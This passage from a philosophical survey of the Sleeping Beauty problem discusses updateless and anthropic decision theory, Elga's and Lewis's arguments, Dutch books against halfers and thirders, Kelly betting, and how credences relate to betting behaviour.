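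*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong introduction, points out that UDT avoids all this. The driver maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² once and has nothing to recalculate at the junction. He also doesn't need a credence about where he is, which helps because that credence depends on the policy he is trying to choose. But nobody disputed that 2/3 is the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein wanted to know whether a driver who can still think at the junction has reason to keep to it, and telling him not to reconsider assumes that he does. The reply from Aumann and colleagues does more to explain why he should keep to the plan, though it uses a credence.

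### Anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) applies the updateless approach to self-locating problems. Armstrong argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. He later gave up that claim, but the theory does not depend on it.

His test case is a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, the researchers offer her a coupon that costs £*x* and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on her credence in tails and on whether she takes her other waking into account. A causal theorist ignores it because buying now does not cause Beauty to buy at the other waking, while an evidential theorist includes it because buying now is excellent evidence that she buys at both. If she wants as much money as possible from the whole experiment, her highest price is as follows.

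| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA (tails 2/3) | 2/3 | 4/5 |

An evidential reasoner using SSA pays as much as a causal reasoner using SIA, and Armstrong notes that the two generally act alike. So if Beauty pays up to 2/3, we can't tell from this which credence she has. If she combined SIA with evidential reasoning, she would buy at 75p, paying once on heads and twice on tails, and lose an average of 12.5p per experiment.

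Armstrong instead starts from what all parties accept: the probabilities an outside observer would give to each world, Beauty's preferences, the fact that her wakings are alike, and ordinary decision theory for cases without copies or amnesia. He then adds three principles.

The first is that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless by then she will have forgotten the commitment or her preferences will have changed. Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to a price for both days, but on Monday she cannot commit herself for Tuesday, because she will forget.

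The second principle is that a problem's history makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. Armstrong needs it for cases like Bostrom's machine, where nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment. He defends it by imagining that Beauty has also forgotten her life before the experiment, and that somebody offers to sell her those memories back just while she makes her decision. It seems she should not buy them, because they would not help her decide.

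His third principle applies to selfish agents and is more controversial. On this principle, if two problems offer the same possible combinations of decisions, with the same utility for each agent under each combination, the agents should decide the same way in both. A causal theorist might suspect that this tacitly relies on evidential reasoning, since it counts only combinations in which the copies act alike. Armstrong replies that even a causal theorist would want other agents, including her own future copies, to follow such a rule.

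He extends the theory to agents who are not exact copies by defining a linking, which is a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents might make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Consider two people who must each choose whether to cooperate, where each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If both believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, so that linking is self-confirming. Believing they will choose differently leads each to defect in the hope that the other cooperates, which makes the belief false. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

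Even slight differences between agents can limit when they can rely on deciding alike. Suppose that at each waking Beauty has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes its colour. Armstrong shows that she can still rely on making the same decision at every waking if the price is below 2/3 or above 2/3 plus 5p, but not if it is in between. Agents who differ more may also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating. Armstrong offers no general rule for dividing them, so he does not present ADT as a complete account of rational choice.

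### What the coupon is worth

On Sunday, Beauty considers what would happen if she bought at every waking. Suppose first that she adds up the gains and losses at all her wakings. She loses *x* once on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails, so her expected gain is

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2.

She buys below 2/3. If she averages over the wakings instead, the tails result counts only once:

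½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*.

The Beauty who averages buys only at prices below 50p. At 60p, she expects to lose 10p and declines, while the Beauty who adds expects to gain 10p and buys. Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for tails, so they differ only in what Beauty wants.

Armstrong distinguishes several kinds of Beauty. One cares only about some cause outside herself, and the money from every waking goes towards it. Another wants the greatest total welfare, and both of these add. A third wants the highest average welfare, which gives 1/2 if only her own wakings count. But suppose she also cares about *m* other people who exist however the coin lands. The average gain is then 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *m*) on tails, and the average loss is *x*/(1 + *m*) on heads. These are equal when

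*x* = 2(1 + *m*)/(4 + 3*m*).

The price is 1/2 when *m* is 0 and approaches 2/3 as *m* grows. It equals the credence in tails that SSA gives Beauty when her reference class contains *m* wakings outside the experiment. Armstrong says that the reference class problem is closely analogous to a known difficulty for people who value average welfare, whose decisions change when the population they care about changes. In this case the two problems match exactly. An arbitrary choice about whom to count oneself among becomes a choice about whom to care about, and a person can at least have reasons for that choice.

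Selfish Beauties are harder to classify. Armstrong calls two of the people that a coin-tossing machine might create Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist on tails, but only one exists on heads, and it is equally likely to be either. A selfish Sleeping Beauty doesn't care about Snow White on tails. Whether she cares about a heads world where only Snow White exists depends on the kind of selfishness. She has no stake in that world if she has what Armstrong calls physical selfishness. If her selfishness is psychological, she cares about whoever exists on heads, because that person has exactly her thoughts and feelings.

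| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

At price *x*, the physically selfish agent's expected gain is ½ − 3*x*/4, so she buys if *x* is below 2/3. The psychologically selfish agent's expected gain is ½ − *x*, so she buys if *x* is below 1/2.

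Armstrong had earlier given selfish agents a single answer, 1/2. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a LessWrong post, argues for 2/3. In its thought experiment, there is a gnome in each of two cells before the machine tosses its coin. A gnome who sees a human appear in its cell adopts that human's goals. A human is certain to appear there on tails but has only a 1/2 chance of appearing on heads, so by Bayes' theorem the gnome's credence in tails rises to 2/3. The gnome therefore advises the human to pay up to 2/3, and the human seems to have no reason to ignore the advice.

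However, the same gnome would advise a human who cares about total welfare to pay up to 4/5, the price at which Beauty loses money. One commenter traced the error to the gnome in an empty cell, which has adopted nobody's goals and so cares about nothing, whereas a human who values total welfare cares even about worlds without her. The gnome's advice is therefore safe only for humans who don't care about worlds in which they don't exist. That makes 2/3 correct for physically selfish agents, but a psychologically selfish agent can disregard the gnome.

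### Two older puzzles

Bostrom invented the Presumptuous Philosopher to show that SIA has absurd consequences. Physicists are about to test two theories that they consider equally plausible. One says the universe contains a trillion observers, and the other says it contains a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary because, under SIA, his own existence already makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more probable. He would keep betting on the larger universe despite strong experimental evidence against it.

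Armstrong supposes there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. If each cares only about himself, he will accept only even odds, because he wins at most one bet in either universe. If each cares about total welfare, he will bet at a trillion trillion to one, because a winning bet in the larger universe benefits a trillion trillion people. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than other cases where a huge benefit outweighs a tiny probability.

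The even odds hold for a psychologically selfish philosopher, but by Armstrong's classification a physically selfish one would bet as SIA recommends. The philosopher who values total welfare also still bets as presumptuously as before. ADT gives him a better reason for his bets, since he need not be nearly certain about physics, but anyone who objected to the bets themselves will still object.

In the Doomsday argument, SSA implies that humanity will probably die out early. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, that the two futures are equally likely, and that you know you are about the 100 billionth human. If you treat yourself as a random draw from all humans who ever live, your chance of having that position is a thousand times greater in the shorter future, so the odds of early extinction rise from even to 1,000 to 1. SIA cancels this effect by multiplying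 the odds of the longer future by 1,000.

Armstrong looks for a decision that would reveal such a fear. Let *X* be an event that ensures humanity's survival and *Y* an unrelated event, each with probability *p*. An agent can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if *X* happens and one that pays £1 if *Y* happens. Let *L* be the total number of humans if *X* happens and *S* the smaller number if it does not. If the agent values average welfare, the first coupon is worth *p*/*L*, because a pound spread over *L* people raises the average by 1/*L*. The second is worth *p*[*p*/*L* + (1 − *p*)/*S*], which is greater. With *p* = 1/2 and *L* ten times *S*, the second coupon is worth 5.5 times as much as the first.

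The agent gives survival its ordinary probability throughout, even though she seems to be betting on doom. She prefers the second coupon because it may pay when there are few people, and a pound then makes a bigger difference to the average. Someone who values total welfare is indifferent between the two coupons. Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities warrant. But ADT uses those probabilities by definition. A defender of the Doomsday argument believes that one's place in history is evidence about the future. Armstrong hasn't shown that this belief is wrong, only how to act without using that evidence.

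### Are rival probabilities really different preferences?

The coupon example suggests more generally that people who follow different anthropic rules differ in what they care about, not in what they believe. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so doubling the weight of tails has the same effect on a choice as doubling everything at stake on tails, and no choice can show which an agent has done. A thirder can be redescribed as someone who gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts both tails wakings in full.

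Dai's original post goes further and treats even prior probabilities as part of a description of what the agent cares about. In the post, an agent has preferences about how a whole collection of possible worlds should turn out. If its preferences about each world are independent of the others, one can represent them by a probability for each world and a utility for each way that world might go.

One objection is that this argument is too general. If doubling the weight on an outcome always affects a decision in the same way as doubling its stake, then a dispute about whether it will rain tomorrow could also be treated as a difference in preferences, and hardly anyone would accept that. A defender of the view needs some way to distinguish Beauty's case from the rain case.

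Armstrong answers that the usual justifications for probability fail there. Long-run frequencies support either answer, depending on whether one counts wakings or runs of the experiment. Arguments that incoherent credences lead to sure losses require consistent updating but permit different starting points. Armstrong replies that philosophers who extend those arguments to Beauty and derive 1/3 have assumed how much she cares about money won at her other waking. Evolution has not given us reliable intuitions either, since our ancestors never experienced duplication or drugs that erase the memory of a day.

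These points make a reasonable case that behaviour and long-run success cannot decide between the two credences, but they don't show that a credence is only a way of representing preferences. A person might have a definite degree of confidence that she could not reveal by betting, and some philosophers reject the link between bets and belief altogether.

### Dai's doubts

By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that its supporters would have done better to present it as evidence that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised. He also worried that treating anthropic rules as preferences "seems to sidestep the problem", and asked whether the treatment is correct and, if so, where the preferences come from.

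One reply is that no theory of choice supplies preferences. Decision theory does not explain why somebody likes chocolate, and it need not explain why she adds or averages. In some cases it is obvious which she should do. If Beauty's winnings go into one bank account and she spends them after the experiment, they add up, so she should buy at any price below 2/3.

But ordinary preferences rarely settle how to weigh one waking against another. Armstrong remarks that it isn't obvious Beauty would give up a chocolate on Monday to have three on Tuesday, when she won't remember Monday by then. Someone who has never thought about this trade-off may still wonder how the coin landed. If the theory requires her to decide how to combine her wakings' welfare before she can act, it replaces one hard question with another that may be no easier.

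Dai's other doubt is about values that refer to oneself. The utility function in UDT ranks whole worlds, so it has no place for a wish like "let this happen to me" when "me" would pick out different people as the agent learns more. Humans appear to have such wishes. Dai had examined them in *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- It could value its own perceptions.
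- It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of itself.
- It could start by caring about everybody and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Dai argues that the first and third designs are not reflectively consistent, meaning that such an agent would want to change how it decides. In an example from the discussion of the post, you are about to be copied, and afterwards one copy must choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, you would want it to choose the two units, since you have no reason to favour either copy. But a selfish copy would take the one unit for itself, so you would make yourself less selfish beforehand if you could. The second design avoids this problem, but it requires a detailed description of oneself in the brain, which nobody is born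 with.

A commenter suggested that an agent doesn't need a description of itself, because it can point to itself. A stored address on a computer picks out the right data as long as it stays on that machine, and a brain might pick out its owner in the same way. This seems a plausible account of ordinary selfishness, but it fails when the agent is copied, because the same pointer then picks out two different people who want different things.

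Armstrong accepts this consequence. Two nationalists can both believe in "my country, right or wrong" and want opposite outcomes because they live in different countries. Selfish copies are in the same position, so his first principle does not let one bind another. His third principle covers this case, and he suggests thinking of it as a deal that all selfish agents would be glad to see everyone follow. He also thinks selfishness is an unstable concept, because agents who could redefine it would have a motive to do so. In his view, we should start with preferences and let them determine which notion of identity is useful, rather than derive preferences from a theory of personal identity.

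This is a better answer than ignoring selfish values, since it gives each kind of selfish Beauty a definite price. But it does not help a woman who wants what is best for herself and doesn't know which kind she is. She would need to know whether the person who wakes on heads counts as her, and halfers and thirders already disagreed about a very similar question. Dai also finds the instability troubling because he does not know what a person should do when she learns that her selfishness came from a series of observations. She might freeze her present values, or she might regard the changes as mistakes and return to caring about everybody.

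Researchers are still working on UDT. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of it to find conditions under which an agent would keep its way of deciding over time. It is also possible to accept UDT and keep credences. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* recommends choosing by policy but argues that, once the policy is fixed, each answer to "which waking is this?" has a definite probability that does not depend on the agent's values. In its example, Beauty sees a clock showing a random time at each waking, which makes her credence in heads 1/3 for the same reason as the incidental details in Neal's method. In the comments, the author admits that a different procedure would give 1/2 and that he has no absolute justification for preferring his own.

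## The view that the question about credence remains

Beauty may know exactly what to do when she wakes and still wonder how the coin landed. Many philosophers think there is a right answer to how confident she should be that it landed heads, whatever she does next. Elga points out that his argument for 1/3 does not depend on betting. David Lewis's 2001 reply, which argues for 1/2, does not depend on it either.

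### Where Elga and Lewis disagree

Elga's argument concerns the three situations Beauty may be in when she wakes: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. It has four steps.

1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two wakings feel the same and the same facts about the world hold at both. So she should already give the two tails situations equal credence.
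2. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin before that waking or after it. Her credence in heads should be the same either way, so we may suppose that they toss it on Monday night.
3. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers have yet to toss a fair coin.
4. Her credence in heads after learning that it is Monday should match the credence she already has in heads on the supposition that it is Monday. So she should give heads and Monday the same credence as tails and Monday.

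All three situations therefore get the same credence, which must be 1/3.

Lewis started from Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. He held that only new evidence about the coin should change it. Like other halfers, he thought waking provides none, so her credence stays at 1/2. Lewis agreed with Elga that the two tails situations deserve equal credence, so each gets 1/4. He also agreed that she should update in the usual way if she learns it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

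The disagreement is therefore quite narrow. Elga starts from Beauty's credence after she learns the day and derives her credence on waking, while Lewis reasons in the opposite direction. "Double halfers" keep 1/2 at both stages, so they must give up the usual rule for updating.

| | Sunday | On waking | On learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
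| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each position has a drawback. On Lewis's view, once Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even though nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis accepted this, arguing that she has learned something about the future, namely that she is not in it yet.

Elga's Beauty lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be, and the researchers have not yet given her the drug. This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which ties a person's present credence to the credences she expects to have later, and which Neal's method also breaks. Elga treats the case as a counterexample to the principle. On Sunday, Beauty treats the time as irrelevant to how the coin lands, but when she wakes she treats it as relevant.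 Her credence in heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Since she is 2/3 confident that it is Monday, her overall credence in heads is 1/3.

These people all seem to use "credence" in its usual sense. They disagree about which plausible rule fails when somebody loses track of time, and pointing out an ambiguity in the wording would not resolve that disagreement.

### Bets against a halfer

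One way to break the deadlock is to look for credences that lead to foolish choices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. If a person is vulnerable to a Dutch book, philosophers often take this as a sign that something is wrong with their credences. The test is fair only if the person knows in advance which bets the bookmaker will offer and when.

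Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) describes a Dutch book that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 if it landed heads. A halfer considers every ticket fair and would want to buy it at a slightly lower price.

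| Beauty's gain | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | −15 | +15 |
| Monday ticket | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday ticket | none offered | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A thirder who considers each ticket separately buys on Sunday but refuses when she wakes. Her credence in heads on waking is 1/3, so the heads ticket has an expected value of 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.33.

Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders, but Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, accepts Hitchcock's objection that it relies on deception. To guarantee a loss, the bookmaker must make his follow-up offer only once even if the coin lands tails. If Beauty knew this, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday and would no longer accept it.

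Hitchcock's bets also fail against some halfers. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory takes her other waking into account, as she did with Armstrong's coupon, so she expects to lose 20 if the coin landed tails. Buying is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20, or −5, and she refuses. Conitzer credits this point to Frank Arntzenius, and to Kai Draper and Joel Pust.

Rachael Briggs generalised it in 2010. Briggs found that causal halfers and evidential thirders are vulnerable to Dutch books, while causal thirders and evidential halfers are not. The bets against an evidential thirder are

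- on Sunday, a gain of 15 on heads or a loss of 15 on tails
- at each waking, a loss of 20 on heads or a gain of 5 on tails.

She values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10, which is 0, so she takes it if offered a small extra payment. She then loses 5 however the coin lands.

| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Thirder | Safe | Vulnerable |

In both safe combinations, Beauty counts the second tails waking once. A causal thirder counts it in her credence, and an evidential halfer counts it in the consequences of her choice. A causal halfer leaves it out, and an evidential thirder counts it twice. On Briggs's result, then, Beauty cannot use bets to decide what to believe until she has chosen a decision theory.

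Lewis's version of halfing has a further problem. Draper and Pust noticed that a bookmaker can tell Beauty it is Monday before he offers the second bet. Suppose that on Sunday she takes a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads, and that on Monday she is offered one that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. Her credence in heads is now 2/3, so she considers the Monday bet fair, yet the two bets together lose 5 either way. The bookmaker offers the second bet only once, so evidential reasoning doesn't help her. Double halfers avoid the loss because their credence in heads is still 1/2 on Monday, so they refuse the second bet.

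### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book that works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders.

In his experiment, Beauty wakes on both days and sees the colour of her room each time. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The four equally likely sequences are white then grey, white then black, black then white, and black then grey.

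Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the sequence black then grey, and each of the other three contains exactly one white waking. Conitzer therefore expects halfers and thirders to agree that each has probability 1/3, so the second coin showed "opposite" with probability 2/3. The same reasoning applies in a black room.

Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin shows grey. Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if that coin showed "opposite".

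| Gain from buying every ticket | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Tickets on waking | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone buys the first ticket, which has an expected payout of 21. A causal theorist refuses the later one because it costs 24 and she expects it to pay 2/3 × 33, or 22. But white and black play symmetrical roles, so an evidential theorist in a white room treats buying now as strong evidence that she also buys in a black room. If the coin showed "opposite", she gains 18 over both days. She values buying at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or 4, so she buys. She does the same in a black room, and is therefore certain to lose 2 overall.

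Conitzer traces her mistake to a biased selection of cases. Seeing white rules out black then grey, the only sequence in which buying in a black room loses money, so she counts the gains from buying in black rooms but not the losses. Before the experiment, always buying the waking tickets has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so an agent who chose her policy then would refuse them.

An evidential theorist could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, but this is hard to believe when the two situations are mirror images. The result weakens the halfer's defence against Hitchcock, because the evidential reasoning it relies on loses her money in this experiment. It doesn't show that her credence was wrong, though, since halfers and thirders have the same credences here.

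### What choices can teach about beliefs

Some decision problems other than Dutch books seem to favour halfers. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer examines how much decision problems can show about de se beliefs, which are beliefs about oneself and one's place in the world.

He begins with a game that James Shaw devised. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time. On heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On tails, she receives one payment for all four days: $100 if she always pressed Left and $200 if she always pressed Right. If she mixed them, the payment depends on her choice on Monday, with $200 for Left and $100 for Right.

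A thirder assigns credence 1/5 to heads, 1/5 to tails and Monday, and 3/5 in total to the other three tails days. Suppose she reasons causally and is sure that she acts the same way at all her other wakings. Her expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Others are all Left | Others are all Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left now | $160 | $180 |
| Right now | $180 | $200 |

Right is better in both cases, so she always presses it and receives $200. Always pressing Left would have earned her $250 on average. Shaw concluded that the thirder gets this game wrong and that the halfer, who presses Left, gets it right.

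Conitzer replies with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes exactly three times, and her payment depends on how often she presses Right: $200 for never, $300 for once, nothing for twice and $100 for three times. If she pressed Left at the other two wakings, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she pressed Right at both, pressing Right again raises it from nothing to $100. A causal reasoner therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200. Halfers and thirders agree about all the probabilities here, so she does badly because she cannot coordinate with herself at her other wakings, not because of her credences.

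He then adds a biased coin that lands heads with probability 99 per cent. If it lands heads, Beauty plays the game just described. If it lands tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so her credence in heads should clearly be 99 per cent. With that credence she presses Right and averages $99. If she got the odds backwards and gave heads 1 per cent, she would press Left and average $201, more than twice as much, but nobody would call that credence correct.

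To exclude such cases, Conitzer considers what he calls additive games. In these, Beauty's actions never affect how often she wakes or what she knows on waking, and the amount each action adds to her total payoff doesn't depend on her other actions. Ordinary bets usually meet these conditions. He proves that in additive games a thirder who reasons causally always maximises her expected total payoff, as calculated before the experiment, while a halfer who reasons causally sometimes doesn't.

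The proof compares the weights that Beauty gives to different wakings. Let *v* be one of the wakings she cannot tell apart, P(*v*) the prior probability of the coin result that leads to it, and π(*v*, *a*) what action *a* adds to her payoff there. In advance, the best action is the one that maximises

Σ P(*v*) × π(*v*, *a*),

where the sum runs over those wakings. A thirder's credence in each waking is P(*v*) divided by the same constant, so her calculation ranks the actions in the same order. A halfer also divides P(*v*) by the number of such wakings that follow the same coin result, so she gives too little weight to results with many wakings.

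For example, suppose that in the original experiment Left pays 3 at a heads waking and Right pays 2 at each tails waking. A causal halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she chooses Left. But always choosing Left has an expected total of 1.5, compared with 2 for always choosing Right.

Evidential reasoning doesn't always fix this. If Left paid 5, it would be the better plan, with an expected payoff of 2.5 against 2 for Right, but an evidential thirder would expect 5/3 from Left and 8/3 from Right, and so would choose Right. Conitzer gives another additive game in which an evidential halfer also chooses badly, for the same reason as in the coloured rooms.

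He concludes that his theorem shows "some merit" in being a thirder but does not settle the matter. A halfer can say that Beauty should act on the beliefs she has when awake, even if this doesn't maximise the payoff she expected on Sunday. The theorem also adds up payoffs across wakings. If Beauty wanted the highest average payoff per waking instead, the halfer's weights would be right in the original experiment, just as averaging her accuracy scores favours 1/2. So anyone who uses the theorem to choose a credence has already chosen to add payoffs across wakings rather than average them.

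Conitzer also imagines a short-sighted Beauty, who receives chocolate as soon as she acts and cares only about the present. If she knew that she would wake on both days and get chocolate only on Tuesday, she would hope that today was Tuesday. In an additive game she could ignore her other wakings, so her actions should reflect her beliefs. But he doubts that such a restricted case can teach us more than the original puzzle. He suggests that at best we may accumulate small pieces of evidence, none of them decisive.

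### Betting for growth

These arguments assume that Beauty wants the highest expected amount of money. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that this is a poor goal for someone who bets repeatedly from the same pot. Suppose a gamble increases your stake by 50 per cent on heads and reduces it by 40 per cent on tails. Its expected value is 1.05 times the stake, but one heads and one tails multiply your money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. If you keep staking everything, you will almost certainly end up with very little.

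The alternative is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. Suppose that at each waking Beauty bets a fraction *b* of her wealth on tails at even odds. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 − *b* on heads and by (1 + *b*)² on tails. Before the experiment, she therefore wants to maximise

½ log(1 − *b*) + ½ × 2 log(1 + *b*).

When she wakes as a thirder and considers a single bet, she wants to maximise

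1/3 log(1 − *b*) + 2/3 log(1 + *b*).

The first expression is 1.5 times the second, so both are largest at *b* = 1/3. Beauty therefore has no reason to change her plan when she wakes. Following it multiplies her wealth by about 1.09 per experiment in the long run. If she were maximising expected wealth, she would bet everything each time, and the first heads would ruin her.

Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow cannot be Dutch-booked, whereas a halfer who follows the same rule can. Suppose the waking bet increases Beauty's wealth by half on heads and reduces it by just under a third on tails, while the Sunday bet reduces it by just over a third on heads and doubles it on tails. A halfer accepts both. On heads she ends up slightly poorer. On tails she takes the waking bet twice and ends up with about 2 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/9, of what she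 started with.

Plan and choice agree here for the same reason as in Conitzer's case, although the goal is different. Taking logarithms turns the multiplied gains into a sum, so each bet contributes separately, as in an additive game. The halfer in the proof also considers each bet alone. An evidential halfer who took both tails wakings into account would calculate ½ log(1 − *b*) + ½ × 2 log(1 + *b*) when she woke, and would also bet 1/3. Briggs's pairing of credences with decision theories therefore still holds when the goal changes from expected money to growth.

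### The dispute in 2026

Zhang defends 1/2, partly because of a puzzle about quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. Peter Lewis considered a quantum version of Beauty's experiment in which tails leads to a second quantum toss that decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday. If both results of the second toss happen, there is a waking on each day, much as in the original experiment. The two tosses give heads 1/2 and each tails waking 1/4. Peter Lewis still preferred 1/3 for the ordinary puzzle, and saw the mismatch as a difficulty for many-worlds. Zhang removes the mismatch by arguing for 1/2 in both cases.

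The comparison gives halfers a physical model for dividing the probability of tails between two wakings. But Hallakoun, Groisman and Vaidman argue that the second toss changes Beauty's situation, because it splits the tails branch in two, whereas in the original both wakings happen in the undivided branch. They derive a credence in heads of 1/3 for the quantum version.

Zhang also disputes Elga's claim that the timing of the toss is irrelevant. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, then Beauty learns that the toss is still to come when she learns that it is Monday. If they tossed it on Sunday, she doesn't learn this, and Zhang calculates that her credence in heads should then be 2/3. Zhang and Lewis therefore reject different steps of Elga's argument, since Lewis accepted 2/3 even for a future toss. However, Zhang starts from a credence of 1/2 that the coin lands heads and it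 is Monday, which thirders reject. It is also unclear why the timing should matter, since people are normally just as unsure about a tossed fair coin hidden under a cup as about one still to be tossed.

Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty" gives another argument for 1/3. A friend rolls a die and shows Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, in an order that depends on the roll. If she sees red, she can rule out heads with a blue paper on Monday. That leaves three equally likely combinations of coin and die, and the coin landed heads in only one of them. The same reasoning applies if she sees blue, so Titelbaum concludes that her credence in heads should already be 1/3 before she sees the paper.

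Zhang answers that "Beauty sees red" and "Beauty sees blue" are not mutually exclusive, since both happen if the coin lands tails. Each has probability 3/4, so one cannot simply average over them, and the probability of heads remains 1/2. The arithmetic is right, but Zhang also accepts that the probability of heads is 1/3 given either colour. Beauty would then apparently be a halfer until she looked at the paper and a thirder afterwards, whatever its colour. Conitzer describes a version of halfing that avoids this by treating her present waking as a random draw from the wakings that actually happen. Seeing red is then certain if the coin landed heads and Monday's paper is red, but has only a 1/2 chance if the coin landed tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

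Zhang rejects causal decision theory for this problem and recommends that halfers use evidential decision theory when they bet. One reason is that if today is Monday, Beauty has not yet made Tuesday's decision, so she should not treat it as fixed. A causal theorist can reply that her choice now still has no effect on a decision she will make after forgetting that choice. Zhang adds that a halfer who reasons causally and foresaw the loss could refuse to take part, but this would save her money without correcting the way she values the bets. Evidential reasoning does protect a halfer from Hitchcock's bets, but Zhang does not answer Conitzer's argument from bets in the coloured rooms.

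Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, defends a credence of 1/3 in heads with the story of a prince who visits Beauty on Monday or Tuesday, chosen at random. If the coin landed heads, he has a 1/2 chance of finding her awake, and if it landed tails, he is certain to. If he finds her awake, his credence in heads should therefore fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

The prince resembles Grumpy, the man who waits for Beauty's telephone call. A halfer can again reply that the prince might have found Beauty asleep, whereas she could never have observed herself asleep. But the prince and Beauty are in the same room and can tell each other everything they know, so a halfer must say that they may still rationally disagree about the same coin. Conitzer notes that John Pittard has defended halfers against a challenge of this kind. Pittard argues that what it is rational to believe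 can depend on one's perspective even after people have shared their evidence.

### Belief and betting

Operationism is the view that a quantity is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. If this were true of belief, a credence of 1/2 in heads would be the same thing as a willingness to bet on heads at even odds. The evidential halfer is a counterexample. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely but refuses an even bet on heads, because she expects to lose twice if the coin landed tails. According to *Bayesian Beauty*, philosophers often accept that halfers should not bet at the odds that match their beliefs, which casts doubt on the general practice of treating credences as betting odds.

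Another reason success at betting is a poor guide to belief is that people can win with mistaken beliefs. Conitzer mentions a gambler who thinks that red comes up two times in three at roulette, bets once and wins. Conitzer's game with the biased coin strengthens the point, because there a player with the mistaken credence earns more on average, rather than winning once by luck.

Somebody who thinks only decisions matter can accept all this and ask what difference the remaining credence makes. In the original experiment, a causal thirder and an evidential halfer accept the same bets. If two people made the same choices in every possible situation and got the same score under every scoring rule, it would seem pointless to insist that one of them had the wrong credence.

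But these two people choose differently in Newcomb's problem, where the causal thirder takes both boxes and the evidential halfer takes one. Once we know from such cases how Beauty reasons, we can infer her credence from her bets, though no single choice is enough to show it. If she reasons causally, adds up her winnings and pays up to 2/3 for Armstrong's coupon, she is a thirder.

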